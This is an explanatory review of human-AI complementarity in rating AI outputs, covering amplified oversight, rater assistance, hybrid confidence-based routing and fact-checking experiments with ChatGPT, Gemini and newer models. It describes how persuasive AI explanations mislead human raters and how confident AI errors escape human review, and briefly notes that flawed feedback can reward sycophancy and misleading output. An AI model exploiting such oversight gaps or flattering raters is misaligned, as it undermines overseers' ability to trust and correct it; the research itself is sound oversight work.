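# Human-AI complementarity in rating: when AI assistance helps human evaluators and when it misleads them

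## What complementarity means and how help and harm are measured

Human-AI complementarity in rating means that people and AI systems together judge AI outputs more accurately than either would alone. A rater is a person who makes such judgments, for example by marking a sentence from a chatbot as accurate or inaccurate. An AI rater is an AI system that makes the same kind of judgment without a human. An assistant is an AI system whose output a person sees while deciding. Researchers score ratings against a gold label, the answer they treat as correct, which they usually get from trained experts.

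Developers need accurate ratings because they train models on them. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a widely used way of turning a raw language model into a chatbot, raters compare or score outputs. Developers then fit a second model, the reward model, to predict the raters' scores, and train the chatbot to produce outputs with high predicted scores. Random rating errors make the training signal noisier. Errors that many raters share do more damage because training reinforces them. If raters tend to approve fluent but false sentences, the chatbot will learn to produce more of them. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) say that unreliable feedback can reward misleading information and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). Developers also use ratings to test finished models and monitor models in use, where a wrong rating can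 leave a fault undetected.

Checking AI output gets harder as the systems improve. Anyone can check a summary of a one-page document, but checking a summary of a legal contract of several thousand pages would take even a specialist lawyer a very long time, and a developer who needs many thousands of ratings cannot pay for that. In her talk *Scalable Oversight*, Bridgers (2024), a researcher at Google DeepMind, described a point at which people can no longer supervise what the models can produce. Her team chose fact-checking as its test case, partly because it is already difficult for people and partly because the right answer is arguably more objective than in judgments of preference or quality, which makes gold labels easier to defend.

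### Amplified oversight and the two routes to complementarity

Research on this problem is usually called scalable oversight, the term Bridgers used. It means using AI to help people supervise AI systems, including systems more capable than their supervisors. In *AGI Safety and Alignment at Google DeepMind*, Shah, Farquhar and Dragan (2024) called it "amplified oversight" instead, because "scalable" can suggest handling a very large number of outputs, whereas they meant the quality of supervision on any single output. They want that supervision to be as close as possible to that of a person who fully understands all the reasons behind what the AI system produced.

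In December 2024 Bridgers, Jain and colleagues made complementarity a goal of this work. People and AI systems have different strengths and weaknesses, they argued, so a combination should in principle give a better signal than raters or AI raters alone. They named two routes:

- **Rater assistance** gives a human rater an AI assistant, which might point out flaws in an output or do part of the checking, while the human still decides.
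- **Hybridization** combines ratings that humans and AI raters have made separately. Both can rate every item, or a rule can send each item to whichever is likely to be more accurate.

The two routes can fail for different reasons. Rater assistance depends on how the person uses the help. A hybrid system, which sends each item to either the human or the AI, never needs to show the rater the AI's opinion, but it does need to predict well which of them will be right. It can base that prediction on the AI rater's confidence, which is the AI's own estimate of how likely its rating is to be correct. Confidence is calibrated if it matches how often the ratings are correct, so that ratings with 70% confidence are right about 70% of the time. Jain and colleagues later used both routes together on a fact-checking task.

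Google DeepMind returned to the subject in April 2025, when it set out its overall approach to technical safety. It treats rater assistance largely as a problem of human-computer interaction, the study of how people use computer systems, and warns that the way assistance is presented could undo its benefit. A rater who is "spoon-fed" a persuasive explanation along with the answer might defer to the assistant every time and so contribute nothing.

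Whether that happens may depend on what the assistant shows the rater. A verdict is the assistant's conclusion, such as "inaccurate". An explanation is its written reasoning for that verdict. Evidence means quotations or documents from outside sources, without the assistant's conclusion. Raters who see only evidence have to reach their own verdict because they have none to copy.

### Why beating the human alone is not enough

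Complementarity sets two bars, and the combination has to clear the higher one:

accuracy (human with AI) > max [accuracy (human alone), accuracy (AI alone)]

Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, called this complementary team performance and showed how easily researchers could overlook the comparison with the AI alone. They collected eight earlier studies in which an AI system's explanations appeared to help people. In one, crowd workers trying to spot fake hotel reviews were right 51.1% of the time alone and 74.6% with the AI's help, but the AI alone was right 87.0% of the time. The team came closer to the AI in a study of income prediction, where people alone scored 65%, the team 73% and the AI 75%. In all eight studies, the AI alone did better than the team.

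A human-AI team that outperforms humans alone, but not the AI alone, can still be worthwhile. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, call this human augmentation and point out that it is the relevant measure where law, ethics or safety rules out full automation. But a developer who only wants the most accurate labels would be paying people and getting less accurate labels than the AI produces alone, although there are other reasons to keep people involved. The human baseline also needs to be stated precisely, because a majority vote among several raters is typically more accurate than one rater, so a team can outperform an individual but not a panel.

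Bansal and colleagues tested whether explanations help when people and the AI can both contribute, using items on which the two were about equally accurate. Their 1,626 participants judged the sentiment of beer reviews or book reviews, or answered logical-reasoning questions from the Law School Admission Test. Every form of AI help produced complementary performance, but explanations added no significant gain over showing only the AI's recommendation and its confidence. Explanations often raised accuracy when the AI was right and lowered it when the AI was wrong, and the two effects nearly cancelled. Adaptive explanations, which also explained the alternative answer when the AI's confidence was low, did not significantly improve overall accuracy either.

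Bansal and colleagues paired people with an AI of similar accuracy, the conditions most favorable to complementarity, so finding it on every task does not show that it is common. The near-cancellation of benefit and harm is more worrying for designers of assistants, because an average that barely changes can result from sizeable amounts of both.

### Over-reliance and under-reliance

Over-reliance is following the assistant when it is wrong, and so doing worse than without help. Under-reliance is failing to use the assistant when it is right. Counting how often raters agree with the assistant measures neither well, because a rater who agrees with a correct verdict may have known the answer anyway.

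Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, get round this by asking for two answers. The person decides alone, then sees the AI's advice, then decides again. First answer, advice and final answer can each be right or wrong, which makes eight combinations. Schemmer and colleagues set aside the four in which the advice merely confirms the first answer, because nobody can tell from those whom the person was relying on. The other four give two ratios:

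- **Relative AI reliance:** of the cases where the person was first wrong and the AI was right, the share in which the person switched to the right answer.
- **Relative self-reliance:** of the cases where the person was first right and the AI was wrong, the share in which the person kept the right answer.

Relative AI reliance and relative self-reliance both range from 0 to 1. A low value on the first means under-reliance on the AI, and a low value on the second means over-reliance. Schemmer and colleagues do not expect anyone to score 1 on both, since some AI errors follow no pattern a person could learn to spot. They call reliance "appropriate" when it lets the team outperform both the human alone and the AI alone.

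Their own experiment again used fake hotel reviews. Each of 199 participants judged 16 reviews, and half also saw highlights on the words that had most influenced the AI's prediction. Relative AI reliance was higher with the highlights, but the difference was only just significant (p = 0.05). Accuracy rose by 2.45 percentage points from first to final answer among participants with highlights and fell by 1.56 points among those without. The difference between these changes was significant, but the groups' final accuracy did not differ significantly, so this is modest evidence for highlights.

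The ratios can move in opposite directions. *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024) found that explanations containing examples raised relative AI reliance by between 0.3% and 32.9% compared with feature-based explanations, and lowered relative self-reliance by between 1.0% and 24.6% compared with no explanation. These intervals are wide, so the size of both effects is very uncertain. The pattern is consistent with examples making people more willing to follow the AI in general, without making them better at telling good advice from bad.

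A single combined score can rise even when people get no better at rejecting wrong advice. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), explanations raised overall appropriate reliance by 2.1 and 3.8 percentage points in two comparisons. But when the advice was wrong, participants overrode it in 40.0% of cases without explanations and 37.7% with them, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The paper cautions against treating the overall gain as evidence that participants got better at telling right advice from wrong.

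Asking people for an answer before they see the AI's advice may also reduce the over-reliance that the experiment is meant to measure. Jain and colleagues cite earlier work in which committing to a decision first had this effect. Researchers can avoid the problem by giving one group help from the start and another group none, then comparing their accuracy on the same items. They can't see who changed their mind with this design, but they can still measure whether help lowers accuracy when the assistant is wrong.

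### Splitting accuracy by whether the assistant is right

Let p be the share of items on which the assistant is right. Then:

assisted accuracy = p × (accuracy when the assistant is right) + (1 − p) × (accuracy when it is wrong)

This is only a weighted average, but it shows differences that a single figure hides. In her talk, Bridgers described how a single figure can mislead a team. The team compares raters with and without help and finds a boost, but then looks separately at the items where the assistant was wrong and finds that raters did worse on them than they would have alone. On the items where the assistant was right, any accuracy below 100% is a sign of under-reliance.

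Suppose raters mark sentences as accurate or inaccurate. The numbers in the table are invented. The first two columns of figures show accuracy on items where the assistant is right and on items where it is wrong. The last two show overall accuracy when the assistant is right 80% or 60% of the time.

| What the rater sees | Assistant right | Assistant wrong | Overall, p = 80% | Overall, p = 60% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
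| No help | 78% | 60% | 74.4% | 70.8% |
| Verdict and explanation | 94% | 30% | 81.2% | 68.4% |
| Evidence only | 86% | 58% | 80.4% | 74.8% |
| (AI rater alone) | 100% | 0% | 80.0% | 60.0% |

When p is 80%, raters with either form of help exceed both baselines, and those who see verdicts do slightly better. When p is 60%, raters who see verdicts do worse than raters with no help, even though nothing about the raters has changed.

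Somewhere in between, the two forms of help must tie. Call them A and B, and write a_right and a_wrong for the accuracy of raters with form A when the assistant is right and when it is wrong, and likewise for B. Form A does better when

p × a_right + (1 − p) × a_wrong > p × b_right + (1 − p) × b_wrong

which rearranges to

p × (a_right − b_right) > (1 − p) × (b_wrong − a_wrong)

On the left is what A gains over B on items where the assistant is right, and on the right what A loses where the assistant is wrong. Setting the two sides equal and solving for p gives the break-even accuracy:

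p* = (b_wrong − a_wrong) / [(a_right − b_right) + (b_wrong − a_wrong)]

For verdicts against evidence in the table, the break-even accuracy is (58 − 30) / [(94 − 86) + (58 − 30)], or 28/36, about 78%. Showing the verdict is better if the assistant is right more often than that, and showing only the evidence is better if it is right less often. Compared with no help, verdicts break even at about 65% and evidence at 20%. If one form is better both on items the assistant gets right and on items it gets wrong, that form is better at any assistant accuracy, and the formula gives a value outside the range from 0 to 1.

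The last row of the table shows why it is hard for assisted raters to beat the assistant alone. A rater who always copies the verdict scores 100% when the assistant is right and 0% when it is wrong, so the rater's overall accuracy is p, the same as the assistant's. To do better, raters have to correct more of the assistant's wrong verdicts than they reject of its right ones. At p = 80%, raters who see verdicts correct 6 wrong ones in every 100 items and reject 4.8 right ones. If the assistant improves to 95% and raters still catch 30% of its errors, they correct 1.5 verdicts in every 100 items, so they beat the assistant only if they accept more than 98% of its correct verdicts.

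Schemmer and colleagues' ratios fit into the same calculation. If there are only two possible answers and people keep their first answer whenever the AI agrees with it, accuracy when the assistant is right equals unassisted accuracy on those items plus the share of those items on which people correct a first mistake. When the assistant is wrong, accuracy equals unassisted accuracy on those items multiplied by relative self-reliance. In the invented example, relative AI reliance is 73% with verdicts and 36% with evidence, while relative self-reliance is 50% with verdicts and 97% with evidence. Which form of help is better also depends on p.

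For the same reason, an experiment's main result depends on its mix of items. The classifier in Schemmer and colleagues' hotel-review study had an accuracy of 86%, but they picked the 16 reviews so that it was wrong on half of them. This is a sensible way to collect enough errors to study, but it gives wrong advice far more weight than it would have in normal use. The changes of 2.45 and −1.56 points therefore do not apply directly to an assistant that is right 86% of the time.

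The break-even figure assumes that raters behave the same way as the assistant's accuracy, p, changes. This may not hold, because raters may come to trust an assistant more when it is nearly always right, and a better assistant's errors may be harder to spot. The figure is therefore most reliable near the accuracy used in the experiment. It is also imprecise when the assistant makes few errors. A test of 200 items with a 90%-accurate assistant contains only 20 errors, and with one rating on each, the estimate of how well raters handle them has a standard error of around 11 percentage points.

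### How often combinations beat the better partner

Vaccaro and colleagues pooled 370 effect sizes from 106 experiments, published between January 2020 and June 2023, that reported results for humans alone, AI alone and the two combined. They measured effects with Hedges' g, which expresses the difference between two averages in standard deviations so that results from different tasks can be compared.

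On average, the human-AI combinations did clearly better than humans alone (g = 0.64) but worse than the human or the AI alone, whichever was stronger (g = −0.23, 95% confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07).

The average combines two opposite results. Human-AI combinations outperformed both humans alone and AI alone when humans were the better of the two (g = 0.46), but did worse than AI alone when the AI was better (g = −0.54). Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with a set of experiments that used the same interface, participant pool and AI accuracy (73%) but different tasks. People classifying bird images were right 81% of the time alone and 90% with the AI. People detecting fake hotel reviews were right 55% of the time alone and 69% with the AI, which was still below the AI's own 73%.

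They suggest this is because people who are good at a task are also good at deciding when to trust themselves and when to trust the AI. The pooled data do not test this hypothesis, but it is plausible at least for the hotel reviews, where people working alone did barely better than chance and had little to go on when they disagreed with the AI. The result is worrying for rating because the gap in ability is likely to widen as AI raters improve. Jain and colleagues respond by looking for the items on which humans are still more accurate and asking for human ratings only on those.

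Rating also usually means choosing between fixed options, and tasks of that kind showed losses (g = −0.27). Tasks in which people created something, such as a text or an image, showed a gain that was not significantly different from zero (g = 0.19). Adding explanations or the AI's confidence made no significant difference on average. In more than 95% of the combinations, the human made the final decision after seeing the AI's input. Only three experiments divided the work between human and AI in advance, and their average gain of 0.22 is too uncertain to support a conclusion.

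These averages may not generalize, because results varied greatly between experiments, most of the tasks came from the laboratory, and the newest study dates from mid-2023, well before today's models. Still, medicine seems to show a similar pattern. According to *Large Language Models in Clinical Trial Recruitment*, a separate meta-analysis of 52 health-care studies found that AI generally helped clinicians, but that teams outperformed both the clinician alone and the AI alone less often than expected.

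Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026) re-examined the 74 papers behind Vaccaro and colleagues' analysis and offered a more hopeful reading in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*. The typical study had a single session of about 30 items, with no practice and no feedback on whether participants were right. Only 10 of the 74 papers gave such feedback in any condition. Explanations without feedback were associated with clear losses (g = −0.31). Explanations with feedback were associated with a gain of 0.30, although that estimate rests on only 24 effect sizes and its interval includes zero. No study varied only feedback, so other differences between the studies could explain the result. If feedback is the cause, developers could use it to train raters, but only on items that already have gold labels.

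## ChatGPT's explanations against retrieved passages

In *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*, Si, Goyal and colleagues (2023) asked whether people check claims more accurately with an AI system's explanation or with passages from Wikipedia. Later studies of rater assistance have repeatedly returned to this comparison. The explanations came from GPT-3.5, the model behind ChatGPT at the time, which is now several generations old.

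The claims came from FoolMeTwice, a dataset of true and false claims that crowdworkers wrote from Wikipedia articles to try to fool the people checking them. One true claim was that only one spacecraft has visited Neptune and that the planet has more than 13 moons. Si and colleagues drew 200 claims, half of them true, that each take at least two sentences of Wikipedia to verify.

They recruited 80 crowdworkers and put 16 in each of five groups. Each person judged 20 claims as true or false, with instructions not to search the web. The groups differed in what they saw next to the claim:

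- **No help:** nothing.
- **Passages:** the ten Wikipedia paragraphs that a retrieval program ranked as most relevant, with an average length of 188 words.
- **Explanation:** a short paragraph from ChatGPT with a verdict and the reasons for it.
- **Two-sided explanation:** one ChatGPT paragraph arguing that the claim was true, beside another arguing that it was false.
- **Passages and explanation:** the ten paragraphs, plus ChatGPT's explanation with citations to them.

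Raters without help were right 59% of the time. Passages raised this to 73% and explanations to 74%. Both gains were significant, but the one-point difference between them was not. Raters took 1.01 minutes per claim with explanations and 2.53 with passages. Based on these overall results, a developer who pays raters by the hour would choose explanations.

The pattern of results changes when the claims are split by whether ChatGPT's verdict was right. The table splits the claims the same way for every group, including those who never saw the verdict. The last two overall figures are approximations calculated from the split.

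| What the rater saw | ChatGPT right | ChatGPT wrong | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| No help | 61% | 49% | 59% |
| Passages | 79% | 54% | 73% |
| Explanation | 87% | 35% | 74% |
| Two-sided explanation | 73% | 56% | about 69% |
| Passages and explanation | 87% | 43% | about 77% |

Raters who read a wrong explanation did worse than chance, and 14 percentage points worse than raters with no help. Si and colleagues report this drop as significant, although with 16 people in a group its standard error is about 8 points. Raters spent about as long on claims with wrong explanations as on claims with right ones, so they do not seem to have been more careful with the wrong ones. Many wrote that the explanation looked convincing, especially when it quoted Wikipedia, or that they knew nothing about the topic and trusted ChatGPT.

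Passages did not help much on these claims either. This is partly because ChatGPT wrote its explanations from the same ten passages, so a failed search made both the passages and the explanations less useful. The passages contained all the necessary evidence for only 81.5% of the claims. ChatGPT was right on 80.4% of those and on 67.6% of the rest, and raters who read the passages also did worse when evidence was missing. ChatGPT's accuracy fell from 78.0% to 59.5% without any passages, about the same as unaided raters' accuracy. Much of the explanations' usefulness therefore came from the retrieval program.

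### Where explanations and passages break even

The break-even formula from the previous section shows why the totals were so close. Explanations beat passages by 87 − 79 = 8 points when ChatGPT was right and lost to them by 54 − 35 = 19 points when it was wrong. The break-even accuracy is therefore

p* = 19 / (8 + 19) ≈ 70%

ChatGPT was right about 78% of the claims. Per 100 claims, raters made about 6 more correct judgments with explanations than with passages when ChatGPT was right, and about 4 fewer when it was wrong. If raters had behaved the same way with an assistant that was right 60% of the time, they would have scored about 66% with explanations and 69% with passages. With an assistant that was right 90% of the time, they would have scored about 5 points higher with explanations. The two scores would have been equal at an accuracy of about 70%, only a little below ChatGPT's.

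The 70% break-even accuracy is a rough estimate because the 8-point gain has a standard error of about 5 points. Break-even accuracy would be 86% if the true gain were 3 points and 59% if it were 13 points.

No group beat ChatGPT's own accuracy of 78%, so none achieved complementarity. For every 100 claims, raters who saw explanations corrected about 8 of ChatGPT's 22 wrong verdicts but rejected about 10 of its 78 right ones, so they would have been more accurate if they had always accepted its verdict. Raters who saw both passages and explanations came close to 78% but took 2.7 minutes per claim.

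A developer could use the time that explanations save to ask three raters about each claim and take the majority answer. If the three judged independently, each with the group's average accuracy on every claim, the majority would be right 95% of the time when the explanation is right but only 28% when it is wrong. Overall accuracy would rise to about 81%, but roughly four in five of the remaining errors would repeat ChatGPT's, and training reinforces such shared errors. The 81% is also optimistic, because raters who read the same explanation are unlikely to err independently.

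### How raters caught wrong explanations

Some of ChatGPT's explanations contradicted its verdicts, which helped raters catch its mistakes. One true claim was that Charles Evans Hughes, the American judge, died in Massachusetts and was buried in New York. ChatGPT called it false, but its explanation placed his death in Osterville, Massachusetts, and his grave in the Bronx. A rater noticed that the explanation seemed to agree with the claim and marked the claim true. Among raters who saw only an explanation and overcame a wrong verdict, 40.7% of the correct judgments relied on such a contradiction. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) similarly found that people relied less on wrong answers when the explanations contained inconsistencies.

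A consistent falsehood is much harder to catch. One false claim was that Joe Torre, a former manager of the New York Yankees, ranked third in baseball history with 2,326 wins, when he actually ranks fifth. ChatGPT was asked to write one paragraph supporting the claim and another refuting it. Both cited Wikipedia and gave the same number of wins, but the first ranked him third and the second ranked him fifth. Raters in the two-sided group saw both paragraphs, with nothing to show which rank was correct, and some chose the wrong one.

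Two-sided explanations still reduced over-reliance. They raised accuracy from 35% to 56% on claims where the one-sided verdict was wrong, but lowered it from 87% to 73% where that verdict was right. Both differences were significant. By the same formula, one-sided explanations give higher accuracy if the assistant is right more than 60% of the time.

Raters most often commented that they had picked the side that sounded stronger (41.8% of comments). In another 26.9%, they mentioned that both sides had reached the same answer, because ChatGPT had failed to argue the position it was given. Some of the benefit may therefore have come from the model's failure to argue both sides. A newer model that can argue either side well would give raters fewer such clues.

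Raters who had both the passages and the explanation could check the facts. When the explanation's verdict was wrong and they still judged the claim correctly, they relied on the passages in 63.5% of cases and on contradictions in the explanation in 15.9%. But they were right on only 43% of the claims with wrong verdicts, against 54% for raters who had the passages alone. The difference could be due to chance, but the result does not suggest that having the passages protects raters from a wrong verdict.

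When raters in the explanation group rejected a correct verdict, 46.4% of the mistakes came from guesses or personal knowledge. One rater accepted a false claim about a music room at Alcatraz based on memories of a tour there. Raters with passages more often misread them or found too little in them to decide.

The experiment has clear limits. Each rater saw only four or five claims that ChatGPT judged wrongly, so the figures in the "ChatGPT wrong" column rest on about 70 judgments per group. Si and colleagues tested one model and one retrieval program. People wrote the claims to be deceptive, whereas a rater of AI output has to find unintentional errors in text that may be mostly correct.

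### Verdicts on news headlines

DeVerna, Yan and colleagues (2024), in *Fact-checking information from large language models can decrease headline discernment*, ran a much larger experiment with the same generation of ChatGPT. Its 2,159 American participants were ordinary news readers rather than paid checkers. Each saw 40 real political headlines, half true and half false, and said either whether each headline was accurate or whether they would share it on social media. Some participants saw only the headlines, some also saw ChatGPT's fact-check, some could choose to see it, and some saw a fact-check written by a human.

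ChatGPT identified 18 of the 20 false headlines as false and gave an unsure answer on the other two. Of the 20 true headlines, it judged 3 correctly and 4 incorrectly, and gave an unsure answer on 13. If unsure answers count as wrong, it was right on 21 of 40 headlines, or 52.5%. DeVerna and colleagues suggest that the true headlines were more recent, so the events were less likely to appear in ChatGPT's training data.

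The study measured discernment, the share of true headlines that people believe minus the share of false ones they believe. Compulsory ChatGPT fact-checks changed discernment by −4.5 percentage points, which was not statistically significant (95% confidence interval −10.0 to 0.9). Optional ChatGPT fact-checks left it almost unchanged, and human fact-checks raised it by 18.1 points.

That contrast does not show that people trust human checkers more. Every human fact-check opened with a plain, correct verdict and added a comment on the publisher's reputation, while ChatGPT's answers were often vague or wrong. DeVerna and colleagues also collected the human fact-check data a year later, at reviewers' request. A fairer test would give both kinds of fact-check the same accuracy and format.

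ChatGPT's individual verdicts did affect belief. When it labelled a true headline false, the share of participants who believed the headline fell by 12.8 points. When it was unsure about a false headline, belief rose by 9.1 points. The rise was measured on only two headlines, so it may reflect those headlines more than unsure answers in general. If it holds up, it matters for assistant design, because an admission of uncertainty is supposed to leave the decision to the reader without making a false statement more credible.

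The 18 correct "false" verdicts, by contrast, did not significantly reduce belief. Human fact-checks barely changed belief in false headlines either, so many readers may have doubted those headlines already. ChatGPT's explanations therefore had little room to improve readers' judgments where it was accurate, but plenty of room to worsen them where it was not. A test of only how many false headlines ChatGPT detected would have scored it at 90% and missed this problem.

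### Newer models

As of October 2026, nobody appears to have published a direct replication of either experiment with a model from 2025 or 2026. Several studies are similar enough to suggest which results might carry over to these newer models.

*To Believe or Not To Believe* (Irons, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) reports a comparison much like that of Si and colleagues. Its 162 participants checked answers that an AI system had extracted from three articles about threatened animals. On average 30% of the answers were wrong, because the researchers had prompted the model for plausible errors. One group had the full article, another had three retrieved passages, and a third had an explanation from GPT-OSS-20B, a small model OpenAI released in 2025.

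Overall accuracy was again similar, at 85.7% with the article, 83.1% with passages and 80.8% with explanations, and the differences were not significant. But participants with explanations accepted 86.5% of the answers, against 64.7% with passages. Together, the accuracy and acceptance rates imply the following split:

| What the participant saw | AI answer right | AI answer wrong |
|---|---|---|
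| Full article | about 91% | about 74% |
| Passages | about 84% | about 81% |
| Explanation | about 98% | about 40% |

The break-even accuracy for explanations against passages is about 74%, close to the 70% from the 2023 experiment. Passages were far more useful on wrong answers this time, probably because the errors were easier to find. For example, one wrong answer placed a Scottish study in Canada.

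The agreement between the two figures is encouraging, but it is partly a coincidence of how the model was instructed. Irons and colleagues told it to justify each answer, right or wrong, although it sometimes argued against a wrong answer anyway. An assistant that tried to judge answers honestly would presumably defend fewer wrong ones, and people would then accept fewer of them.

Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) also tested two-sided explanations, in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*. They showed high-school graduates answers from DeepSeek R1, a reasoning model released in 2025, to difficult science and mathematics problems from an Indian entrance exam. Half of the answers were wrong. Participants who saw only the answer accepted 54.2% of the wrong ones. One-sided explanations raised this to 58.0%, and two-sided explanations lowered it to 46.9%. For correct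 answers, the acceptance rates were 60.4% with no explanation, 74.0% with one-sided explanations and 67.7% with two-sided explanations.

Based on these figures, the break-even accuracy for one-sided against two-sided explanations is about 64%, again near the 60% from Si and colleagues. But with 25 people in each group and four wrong answers per person, a 7-point difference could easily be due to chance. Palod and colleagues call two-sided explanations the only form of help that improved judgments of both right and wrong answers, but in their results, summaries of the model's reasoning also improved both, by a smaller amount.

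Fact-checks of headlines look more effective when the model can search the web. In *On the Effectiveness of Fact Checking Information from Politically Congruent and Incongruent Large Language Models* (He, Horne and Nevo, 2026), 705 Americans questioned chatbots that were based on GPT-5.1, an OpenAI model from late 2025, and used either left-leaning or right-leaning news sources. Participants rated their trust in each headline before and after the conversation. Trust in true headlines rose and trust in false ones fell, even when the chatbot's politics differed from the participant's. But wrong and inconclusive answers also changed people's trust significantly, a weakness DeVerna and colleagues had also found. The newer experiment changed the model, added search and let people ask follow-up questions, so it can't show which of these made the fact-checks more effective.

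Another option is hybridization, in which raters don't need to see the AI's verdict. Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026) tested a version of it in *Beyond AI advice*, using the headline data and nine other datasets. In their procedure, a human and an AI system judge each item separately, and a second human decides if they disagree. This was more accurate than showing people the AI's advice in all ten datasets, by 0.2 to 6.6 percentage points.

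When the AI was wrong, though, the procedure was about 12 points less accurate than advice, because the second human often made the same mistake independently. It was still more accurate overall because it was about 10 points more accurate when the AI was right, which was 77% of the time. The procedure requires a second human judgment on 22% to 49% of the items.

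## Google DeepMind: letting the AI rate what it is sure of

Asking a second person to settle disagreements between a human and an AI still takes at least one human judgment on every item. Jain and colleagues tried a form of hybridization that needs far fewer, accepting the AI's rating wherever its confidence was high and using human ratings only for the rest. The combined ratings were more accurate than either the human or the AI ratings alone, but the gain was small, and the method limits how large the gain can be.

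### The sentences and the raters

The test set contained 1,918 sentences from answers that Google's chatbot, then called Bard, gave in late 2023 and early 2024. The prompts were a representative selection from real users, so the errors came from ordinary use, unlike the deliberately deceptive claims in Si and colleagues' experiment. A typical sentence is "These elements act as fertilizers for algae", from an answer about why some lakes are green. Raters also saw the whole answer, which they needed here to learn that the elements were phosphorus and nitrogen.

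The gold labels came from people trained in fact-checking. Three of them labelled each sentence accurate or inaccurate, and the majority label became the gold label. Jain and colleagues dropped any sentence that at least one of the three thought did not need checking.

In the first wave of the study, people recruited through Prolific, an online platform for research participants, rated the same sentences. Jain and colleagues had screened these raters for general competence but not for fact-checking skill. The raters could search the web but had no AI assistant, and each sentence received 5.32 ratings on average. They could also answer "unsupported" or "disputed", which counted as ratings of "inaccurate". Answering that they could not confidently assess a sentence counted as wrong. This rule could lower only the human scores, because the AI always gave a verdict.

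### How the AI fact-checker works

Jain and colleagues built the AI rater by fine-tuning Gemini 1.5 Pro, a Google model that newer ones have since replaced, on fact-checks written by skilled human raters. It works through each sentence in five steps:

1. **Split.** The model breaks the sentence into factual claims. A sentence calling strawberries a good source of vitamin C becomes two claims: that they contain the vitamin, and that the amount is a significant part of the recommended daily intake.
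2. **Search.** It searches the web for evidence for and against each claim, with around five results per query, and continues until it has enough to decide.
3. **Select.** It picks the most relevant quotations from the results. A separate program checks that each one matches the search result word for word.
4. **Reason.** It writes a short explanation for each claim, citing the quotations, and rates the claim. For the strawberries, one source gives an adult's daily need as 40 mg and another gives 58.8 mg per 100 g of fruit, so the second claim is accurate.
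5. **Rate.** It rates the whole sentence accurate only if every claim in it is accurate.

The word-for-word check prevents the model from inventing quotations, but a genuine quotation can still be irrelevant or come from an unreliable page.

To get a confidence score, Jain and colleagues ran the model 50 times on every sentence. The runs differ because a language model chooses its words partly at random. A program discarded the badly formatted runs, which left an average of 33.25 per sentence. The majority verdict among these became the AI's rating, and the share of runs that agreed with it became the confidence. For example, if 20 of 33 remaining runs end in "accurate", the confidence in that rating is 20/33, or 0.61. Because there are only two possible verdicts, confidence lies between 0.5 and 1.

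This score directly measures consistency. It is a good guide to accuracy only if the model's verdicts tend to vary on the sentences it gets wrong. If every run finds the same misleading web page, the model can be wrong with a confidence of 1.

### What the human ratings added

Individual raters were right 75.1% of the time, the majority vote of each sentence's raters 80.6%, and the AI 87.7%. A developer choosing among them would therefore use the AI.

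But the AI did much worse on the 280 sentences where its confidence was 0.62 or lower. It was right on 60.5% of them, significantly less than the human majority vote's 71.3% (p = 0.006). When Jain and colleagues used the human ratings for these 280 sentences and the AI's for the other 1,638, overall accuracy rose to 89.3%, significantly above the AI alone (p = 0.012). In the table, the figures for the 1,638 high-confidence sentences and all those in the last row are calculated from the published figures.

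| Source of ratings | 280 low-confidence sentences | 1,638 high-confidence sentences | All 1,918 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI alone | 60.5% | about 92% | 87.7% |
| Human majority vote alone | 71.3% | about 82% | 80.6% |
| Humans on low confidence, AI on high | 71.3% | about 92% | 89.3% |
| Perfect humans on low confidence, AI on high | 100% | about 92% | about 93.5% |

The gain over the AI alone depends on two quantities:

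gain = share of items sent to humans × (human accuracy on those items − AI accuracy on those items)

Here that is 280/1,918 × (71.3 − 60.5), or about 1.6 percentage points. Using the human ratings produced a net gain of about 30 correctly rated sentences.

Even if humans had rated all 280 low-confidence sentences correctly, overall accuracy would have been about 93.5%. The AI was right on about 1,682 of the 1,918 sentences, including 169 of the 280 low-confidence ones. That leaves about 1,513 correct ratings among the 1,638 high-confidence sentences, or about 92%. Adding 280 correct human ratings brings the total to about 1,793 of 1,918.

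About 206 errors remained after the human ratings, and roughly 125 of them were confident AI errors that no human rater would see. Better raters and the AI assistance that Jain and colleagues later tested on the low-confidence set can reduce only the other 80 or so.

A higher threshold would send humans more of the AI's confident errors, but also more sentences that the AI already rates correctly. In the first wave, hybridization beat the AI alone only at thresholds below about 0.74.

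Letting the AI rate the sentences it was sure of reduced human work much more than it improved accuracy. Rating the whole set took about 800 paid hours, but only the 15% of sentences where the AI had low confidence needed human ratings. If those sentences take no longer to rate than the others, giving each the same number of ratings would take about 117 hours.

### Calibrated confidence and errors that are not shared

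Hybridization works only if the AI's confidence falls when its accuracy falls and the humans don't fail on the same items as the AI. Yáñez, Luo and colleagues (2025) call these conditions calibration and diversity in *Confidence-weighted integration of human and machine judgments for superior decision-making*.

Both held in the Google DeepMind data. If its confidence were perfectly calibrated, the AI would be right on 50% to 62% of the low-confidence sentences, and it was right on 60.5%. The AI's accuracy was about 32 points lower on the low-confidence sentences than on the high-confidence ones, while the human majority's was only about 11 points lower. If human accuracy had also been 32 points lower, at around 50%, using the human ratings would have made the result worse.

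The theory behind the second condition comes from *Bayesian modeling of human–AI complementarity* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2022). The researchers had 145 people and five image-recognition systems sort distorted photographs into 16 categories, then combined the answers and confidence of two humans, two machines, or one of each. Across images, a human's confidence correlated with a machine's at about 0.4, compared with about 0.7 for two humans and 0.65 to 0.75 for two machines. The second judgment in a pair therefore added more new information when one came from a human and the other from a machine.

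In their model, each judge receives a signal about the right answer, blurred by noise. Let h and m be the strength of the human's and the machine's signals relative to the noise, and ρ the correlation between the two. The strength of the combined signal is

r = √[(h² + m² − 2ρhm) / (1 − ρ²)]

and a higher r always means higher accuracy. Suppose that humans and machines are equally good, with h = m = 1. A human and a machine with ρ = 0.4 reach r = 1.20, while two humans with ρ = 0.7 reach only 1.08. Now make the machine better, with m = 1.5. The human-machine pair reaches 1.56, which is still more than the machine alone, but two such machines with ρ = 0.7 reach 1.63. With these correlations, the second machine becomes the better partner once the machine's signal is about 27% stronger than the human's.

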